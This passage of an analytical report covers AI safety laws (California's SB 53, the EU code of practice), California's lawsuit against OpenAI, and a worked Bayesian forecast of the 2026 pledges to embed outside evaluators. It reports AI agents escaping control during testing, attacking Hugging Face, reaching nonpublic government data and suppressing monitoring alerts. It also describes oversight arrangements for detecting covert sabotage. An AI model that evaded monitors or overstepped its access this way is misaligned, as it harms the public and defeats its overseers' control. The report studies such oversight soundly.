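For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

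The laws still don't cover everything that safety advocates or some companies want. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York already require companies to publish frameworks and system cards, and proposes adding regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators. Congress could override the state laws, which is called preemption. In his November essay Amodei opposed most preemption and wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". He also wrote that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes (Mowshowitz). If Anthropic's lobbyists support a bill with broad preemption, that will be good evidence against using his statement to predict what the company will do.

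### Does legal force make policies weaker?

A company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate steps" carries almost no risk of prosecution, unlike a promise to "pause training if a model passes this test." SB 53 specifies which topics a framework must cover but lets each company decide how strict to be on most of them.

The clearest sign of this so far is the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. Mowshowitz takes it as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". The reason may also be innocent, since lawyers often separate what a statute requires from more ambitious plans that the company expects to change. Either way, the more detailed promises remain voluntary.

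Kaplan's stated reason, the pace of competitors, explains better than SB 53 why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. If the separate document kept that pledge voluntary, the law didn't make it any riskier to keep. The small fine is another reason to doubt that the law had a strong effect. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million was about eight minutes of sales. Companies probably care more about the publicity and the risk that investors or customers will use a proven violation in their own lawsuits.

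SB 53 may strengthen the weakest frameworks while making the strongest ones vaguer. In December 2025 xAI's framework lacked three of the nine elements that METR looks for. The law now requires a company like that to address a list of topics and explain its changes in public. Nobody has tested whether the law has both effects, but a researcher could do so fairly easily by counting the definite, checkable commitments in each company's legally binding document and comparing the total with that in its 2025 policy. A fall at Anthropic and OpenAI and a rise at xAI would be evidence of both effects.

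### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and argued, as it had when explaining the release, that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No penalty is publicly known to have followed. Only the attorney general, an elected official, can seek one under SB 53, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade that one person to act.

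That official, Rob Bonta, had been preparing to enforce AI laws. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". On November 16, 2026, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

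Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and misled the public about its safety. He called the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and speed first (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). Announcing the complaint, he said the attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models gained access to nonpublic data from Australian government websites in June.

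OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the allegations. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models broke into other companies' systems, which supports Pusateri's point about fairness but wouldn't make OpenAI's conduct lawful.

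Press accounts mention two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one under public nuisance law, but none under SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack isn't known to have hurt anyone. The older laws are more flexible. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements to the public, so a safety promise on a company's website can have legal consequences even if no AI statute mentions it.

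The fines could be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the total would be $400,000. It would be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. The other remedies are more important. The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order would make some of OpenAI's promises enforceable, but it would not apply to OpenAI's rivals.

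The case may take years to resolve. California cities and counties began a public nuisance case against makers of lead paint in 2000, and it ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. That is only one example, but it gives forecasters reason to doubt that there will be a final judgment by the end of 2027. An early settlement in which OpenAI accepts specific testing rules is more likely in that time, and the company has said it wants to cooperate.

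The suit could also make companies less open, because much of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. These include an October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press). If system cards and incident reports become vaguer after November 2026, that wouldn't show that the models have become safer. Legal duties to report incidents reduce this problem, but only for incidents that fit the legal definition.

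The federal government has moved more slowly. On September 30, 2026, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. The inquiry could end without any accusation. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about safety, and it also enforces antitrust law. It could therefore end up judging both whether the companies kept their safety promises and whether they may agree to slow down.

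## A worked forecast: the September 2026 pledges to admit outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, though no law required it. The promises are a good test for a forecaster because the rivals made them on the same day, in similar words, and the first results came within ten weeks.

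### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". They would check whether the company follows its own safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models' alignment during training. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the details from his essay: desks in Anthropic's offices, entry badges, company computers, and permissions comparable to those of the internal teams that assess risk. Evaluators could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavorable. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's.

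Altman replied on X the same day. He called "having independent evaluators with employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). He said OpenAI would have more to share soon, but he gave no date, named no evaluator and did not mention publication. "The same" could therefore mean everything Amodei had described or only the access.

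OpenAI's later statements that month were more guarded. On September 14 Altman wrote that the company was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", which is a weaker commitment than "we will do the same". But he also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, which removed one possible excuse for delay (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). OpenAI then said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and should agree with the company on scope and access before testing starts. This was an early sign of a narrower plan, since employees don't usually need to agree on what they will examine before they start.

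Press coverage made the pledges look further along than they were. The headline of Nolan's (2026) Fortune report, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, presented the access as already in place, but Anthropic didn't announce that any evaluator had it until a month later.

### A pilot, a negotiation and a warning

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. According to CNA, OpenAI had someone accompany both researchers on site, and the devices it lent them never left the premises. The researchers found weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the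 summary, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose the redactions. The nonprofits made the pilot public on October 22, too late for an outsider to use it in a September forecast.

The two nonprofits' investigation of the Hugging Face attack was public by then. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of worry that developers might stop inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Needing a company's permission gives evaluators a reason to be polite, even if nobody asks them to be.

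In late September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab they have other significant business with. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

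Negotiations with other evaluators were difficult. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, cites two people who said that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

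Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

That same week, the three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed warned that the company might go back on its promise. Balesni worried in particular that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, according to KJZZ. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

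### What Anthropic has done

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

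These terms are close to what Amodei promised, but no other evaluator has them yet. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but can, like METR, publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

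The published terms are Anthropic's own account, and METR did not immediately comment to Reuters. A day earlier, METR had proposed, among other things, that developers allow private interviews with staff. Encouraging employees to talk does not guarantee that their managers won't find out what they said.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Firms like his would gain from more auditing, but he has a point, since Anthropic has about 880 employees for each METR evaluator. Still, a small team doesn't break Amodei's pledge, which didn't specify a number.

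### What OpenAI agreed to

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that it called embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training. Its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some findings.
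- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and also plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.

OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo, whose terms are the best documented, will have six people working at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,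 Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The staff rules are the clearest departure from employee-like access. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored would have to do so knowing that the company will hear about the meeting. The rule is especially unhelpful so soon after OpenAI dismissed two researchers who say it objected to their contact with outside groups.

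Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back" (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

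OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

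*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more favorable. Mowshowitz considers all four organizations credible and their investigations valuable, but he concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent assessment of a company's controls, and did not mention Altman's post. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. However, The Information reported that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, so it may be hard to influence with money.

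The table compares the terms with Amodei's description, which Altman said OpenAI would match. The last column relies mostly on Apollo's agreement.

| | Promised on September 12 | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety measures, incidents and alignment during training | Risks, incidents and practices | One or two set tasks for each organization |
| Internal systems | Comparable to internal risk teams | Roughly equivalent to risk teams, with three exclusions | Whatever each task needs, without Slack |
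| Staff contact | Direct | Staff encouraged to share information | Approved staff; OpenAI must know about others |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | No editorial control | No veto | Apollo publishes two reports, with limits on what staff say |

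OpenAI's new terms are better than its summer pilot's, which did not let the researchers disclose redactions on their own. The new terms still fall well short of the promise on scope and staff contact. Altman never used the word "permanent", so the four-month limit on Apollo's work counts against him only if "the same" included everything Amodei had said.

### The question and a starting point

Suppose a forecaster had asked on September 13, 2026 whether OpenAI would keep Altman's promise by the end of the year. A usable question needs definitions that don't depend on what the forecaster later thinks of OpenAI:

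- **Met in full:** at least one independent evaluator can choose what to investigate, use internal systems much as safety staff do, talk to employees without prior approval, and publish its conclusions without the company's approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can disclose.
- **Met in part:** after September 12, OpenAI signs an agreement that gives at least one independent evaluator access to nonpublic systems, but the terms fail at least one of those tests.
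- **Not met:** OpenAI signs no such agreement.

The date in the middle definition matters because METR and Redwood had already worked inside OpenAI that summer. Without the date, Altman's promise could count as partly kept on the day he made it. The definition also requires only a signature. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that Apollo's pilot had no announced start date. A question requiring evaluators to be at work by December 31 would therefore be harder to settle.

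The forecast can start from the record of past promises. Frontier developers usually do something about a specific public promise, as they did with safety frameworks, but often late or in a narrower form. Companies kept hardly any of the six promises examined earlier both on time and exactly as outsiders had understood them. That record supports only a rough guess. Altman also had less than sixteen weeks to keep his promise.

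A reasonable prior is a 20% chance that OpenAI keeps the promise in full, a 45% chance that it keeps it in part and a 35% chance that it does not keep it at all. Someone who expected companies to move faster might lower the chance of complete failure to 25%, and someone who distrusted Altman might raise it to 60%.

### Four updates

The odds of three outcomes are easiest to write as three numbers, 20 : 45 : 35. Each piece of evidence multiplies the numbers for the outcomes it favors by its likelihood ratio, and dividing each resulting number by their total gives the probabilities. The ratios here are illustrative and were chosen after the outcome was known, so they can show how to combine evidence but not how well a real forecaster would have done.

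The wording of Altman's post mostly favors a partial result. He would more likely have named an evaluator or a date if OpenAI had already decided on full access, and more likely have said only that he welcomed outside scrutiny if it planned nothing. If such a post is twice as likely before a partial result as before either of the other outcomes, the odds become 20 : 90 : 35.

OpenAI's incentives favored admitting someone. After the Hugging Face attack, it needed to reassure lawmakers, customers and its own researchers, and admitting a few evaluators would disrupt the business much less than delaying another model. A ratio of 3 for some access over none gives 60 : 270 : 35. OpenAI also had a reason to limit access, because it had trade secrets to protect, but that concern may explain Altman's vague wording, which has already been counted.

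Coordination made the promise easier to keep. Anthropic had committed itself regardless of what its rivals did, so OpenAI would not be the only company exposing its systems to outsiders. Journalists could also compare the two companies. Applying a ratio of 2 for some access over none gives odds of 120 : 540 : 35, so on September 13 the forecast would have been about 17% for full, 78% for partial and 5% for not met.

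The dismissed researchers' warning came almost four weeks later. Korbak had worked with METR, so he had recently seen how the company dealt with outside evaluators. But all three researchers were in a dispute with OpenAI, so their pessimism is less surprising, and they said only that it might walk back the promise. Suppose such a warning is twice as common when a company will fall short, partly or completely, as when it will keep its promise in full. The odds become 120 : 1,080 : 70.

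| After counting | Ratio | Odds (full : part : not met) | Full | Part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 20 : 45 : 35 | 20% | 45% | 35% |
| Wording | 2 for part | 20 : 90 : 35 | 14% | 62% | 24% |
| Incentives | 3 for full or part | 60 : 270 : 35 | 16% | 74% | 10% |
| Coordination | 2 for full or part | 120 : 540 : 35 | 17% | 78% | 5% |
| Employees' warning | 2 for part or not met | 120 : 1,080 : 70 | 9% | 85% | 6% |

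The warning's main effect was to halve the chance of full access, though it also slightly raised the chance that OpenAI would do nothing. Balesni's more specific fear about METR had not come true by November, because METR was one of the four organizations that signed.

### How much depends on the ratios

Nobody can measure these ratios, so a forecaster should check how much the forecast changes if the ratios are wrong. Halving them turns the three ratios of 2 into 1, so that evidence no longer changes the odds, and leaves a ratio of 1.5 for incentives. The odds are then 30 : 67.5 : 35. Doubling them gives ratios of 4, 6, 4 and 4, and odds of 480 : 17,280 : 140.

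| Ratios | Full | Part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 23% | 51% | 26% |
| As chosen | 9% | 85% | 6% |
| Doubled | 3% | 97% | Below 1% |

A partial result is the most probable each time, but the confidence varies widely. A journalist deciding whether to prepare a story about a broken promise would act differently if the chance of one were 26% rather than 1%. The prior matters less than one might expect. With the original ratios, a prior of 10% full, 30% partial and 60% not met still gives an 80% chance of a partial result.

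The four pieces of evidence are also not fully independent. Anthropic's decision to go first and the pressure on OpenAI both owed a lot to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's pledge added to that pressure. A forecaster who decided that coordination added nothing to incentives would leave it out and get 9%, 81% and 10%, almost doubling the chance of no agreement at all.

A forecaster could also have counted evidence twice when using other news from that autumn. Reuters' account of the companies seeking editorial control came from unnamed people familiar with the talks. Counting it as another ratio of 2 against full access would lower the chance of full access from 9% to 5%. That would be a mistake if those people had issued the warning themselves or got their information from those who did. The White House Accord of September 29 gave OpenAI another reason to sign agreements with evaluators,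 but it grew out of some of the same political concern that the forecaster had already counted.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, used earlier for Kokotajlo's forecast of AGI, also works for a question with several outcomes. The forecaster adds up the squared differences for all of them, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. (For a yes-or-no question, this comes to twice the single squared difference used earlier.)

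By the end of November OpenAI had met the promise in part. It could still widen its assessors' access in December, so the scores are provisional. The October forecast of 9%, 85% and 6% gets

(0.09 − 0)² + (0.85 − 1)² + (0.06 − 0)² = 0.0081 + 0.0225 + 0.0036 ≈ 0.03

Here are some other forecasts for comparison. The last two are invented examples of people who trusted or distrusted Altman almost completely.

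| Forecast | Full | Part | Not met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October, ratios doubled | 3% | 97% | Below 1% | Below 0.01 |
| October, ratios as chosen | 9% | 85% | 6% | 0.03 |
| September 13, ratios as chosen | 17% | 78% | 5% | 0.08 |
| October, ratios halved | 23% | 51% | 26% | 0.36 |
| Prior alone | 20% | 45% | 35% | 0.47 |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Distrusted Altman | 5% | 15% | 80% | 1.37 |
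| Trusted Altman | 90% | 8% | 2% | 1.66 |

The forecast with doubled ratios looks best here because it was the most confident and the favored outcome occurred. If OpenAI had signed nothing, that forecast would have scored 1.92, worse than the 0.85 for the forecast with halved ratios. Over many questions, a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98). If they report 100%, they can expect 0.60, because they will score 2 the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen.

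Even a real forecast with a score of 0.03 would show very little by itself. "Met in part" covers everything from one evaluator with access to a single system to a team that lacks only access to Slack, so it was the easiest outcome to predict. A question about one term, such as whether evaluators could talk to any employee without OpenAI's knowledge, would have been harder to forecast and more useful. Better evidence would be a long series of forecasts in which events given an 85% chance happen about 17 times in 20.

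On the terms announced in October, Anthropic's pledge meets the definition of "met in full" for one evaluator, assuming that METR's access works as Anthropic describes. If the forecaster had applied the September 13 probabilities for OpenAI to Anthropic, the score would have been 1.29, much worse than guessing equal chances.

The two promises differed in ways a careful reader could have seen on the day. Amodei specified desks, badges, staff contact and publication rights, and his commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Suppose the forecaster assumes such wording is twice as likely if full access follows as if either other outcome does, keeps the ratio of 3 for incentives and makes no adjustment for coordination. The odds become 120 : 135 : 35, or 41% for full, 47% for partial and 12% for not met. That forecast scores 0.57, only a little better than assigning equal chances to all three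 outcomes, even with hindsight.
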